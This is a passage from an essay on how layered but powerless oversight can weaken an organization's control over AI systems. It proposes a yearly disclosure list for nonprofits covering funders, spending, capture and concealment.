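*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* describes how added oversight could make things worse. A bank that uses AI to approve loans might divide responsibility among its technology, compliance, legal, data and lending departments. Each can raise a concern, but it may be unclear who can switch the system off, so staff wait for one another to act when something goes wrong. Some of the bank's new oversight committees have no veto and exist mainly to reassure regulators. The bank may also rent its model from a company whose updates it cannot inspect.

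The paper turns this into six propositions but tests none of them, and they would be hard to test. If banks with the most committees had the least control over their systems, the committees might be the cause, or the banks might have created them because their systems were already hard to control. A researcher would need to follow similar organizations before and after a new rule and measure how quickly each could stop a faulty system.

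More oversight can also strengthen control if it comes with authority. An AI company that gives one safety officer the power to halt a release adds a layer of oversight and makes it clearer who decides. A donor or regulator can ask about past decisions instead of relying on the organization chart: who last stopped a project, how long it took and whether anyone overruled them.

### A yearly disclosure list

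A small nonprofit could publish the following list once a year. News organizations provide models for some of it. Poynter, a journalism institute, names funders that give $50,000 or more. The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, avoids anonymous donations and prominently discloses every outside partner to readers.

| What to publish | Gap it would expose |
|---|---|
| The mission statement, with every change since last year marked, dated and explained | Drift, or a change of goals that nobody announced |
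| Each checkable promise, marked as kept, broken or not yet tested | Policy-practice decoupling |
| The best evidence that the work serves the mission, and what result would make the organization stop it | Means-ends decoupling |
| Spending and staff numbers for each program, in the same categories as last year | Drift toward work that funders prefer |
| Every funder above a set amount, the original source of any regranted money, and the share of income from unnamed donors | Dependence on one source, or a hidden sponsor |
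| Computing power, model access and loaned staff, with the cost of replacing them | Dependence that the accounts leave out |
| Findings that a funder or client delayed, changed or blocked, or at least how many | Capture |
| Financial ties and job talks that affected the year's work, with names removed where necessary | Capture through individuals |
| Bills supported or opposed, coalitions joined, and who paid for them | Private lobbying against a public position, or support for a front group |
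| The number of people under agreements not to criticize the organization, and how staff can report a concern | Concealment |
| Large gifts refused or returned, with reasons | A difference between the stated funding policy and the real one |

The threshold for naming funders should depend on the organization's size. For a nonprofit with $2 million in income, Tarbell's $10,000 threshold is 0.5 percent of that and Poynter's $50,000 threshold is 2.5 percent. Either would reveal any donor large enough to control the nonprofit. The nonprofit should combine a donor's gifts with those from the donor's relatives and related companies, because a sponsor could otherwise stay under the $10,000 threshold by sending ten gifts of $9,000. It can keep a vulnerable donor's name private if it publishes the amount and states whether the donor has a financial interest in its work.

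Some entries will be easier to fill in than others. In September 2026, Tarbell announced on its Manifund fundraising page that it had returned $28,650 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the collapse of FTX. The explanation was clear, but the sum was only about 0.1 percent of the funding in Manifund's database. Readers would learn more from a refusal that forced an organization to cut staff.

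A dishonest nonprofit could lie on every line of the list, but an employee, a former client or a funder's own records could then contradict its specific false statements. Leaders who deceived their donors would also find it harder to blame the result on drift. An honest nonprofit should be able to complete the list in a few days. If it can't work out how much of its money comes from one source, or which promises it has kept, its board and its donors both need to know that.
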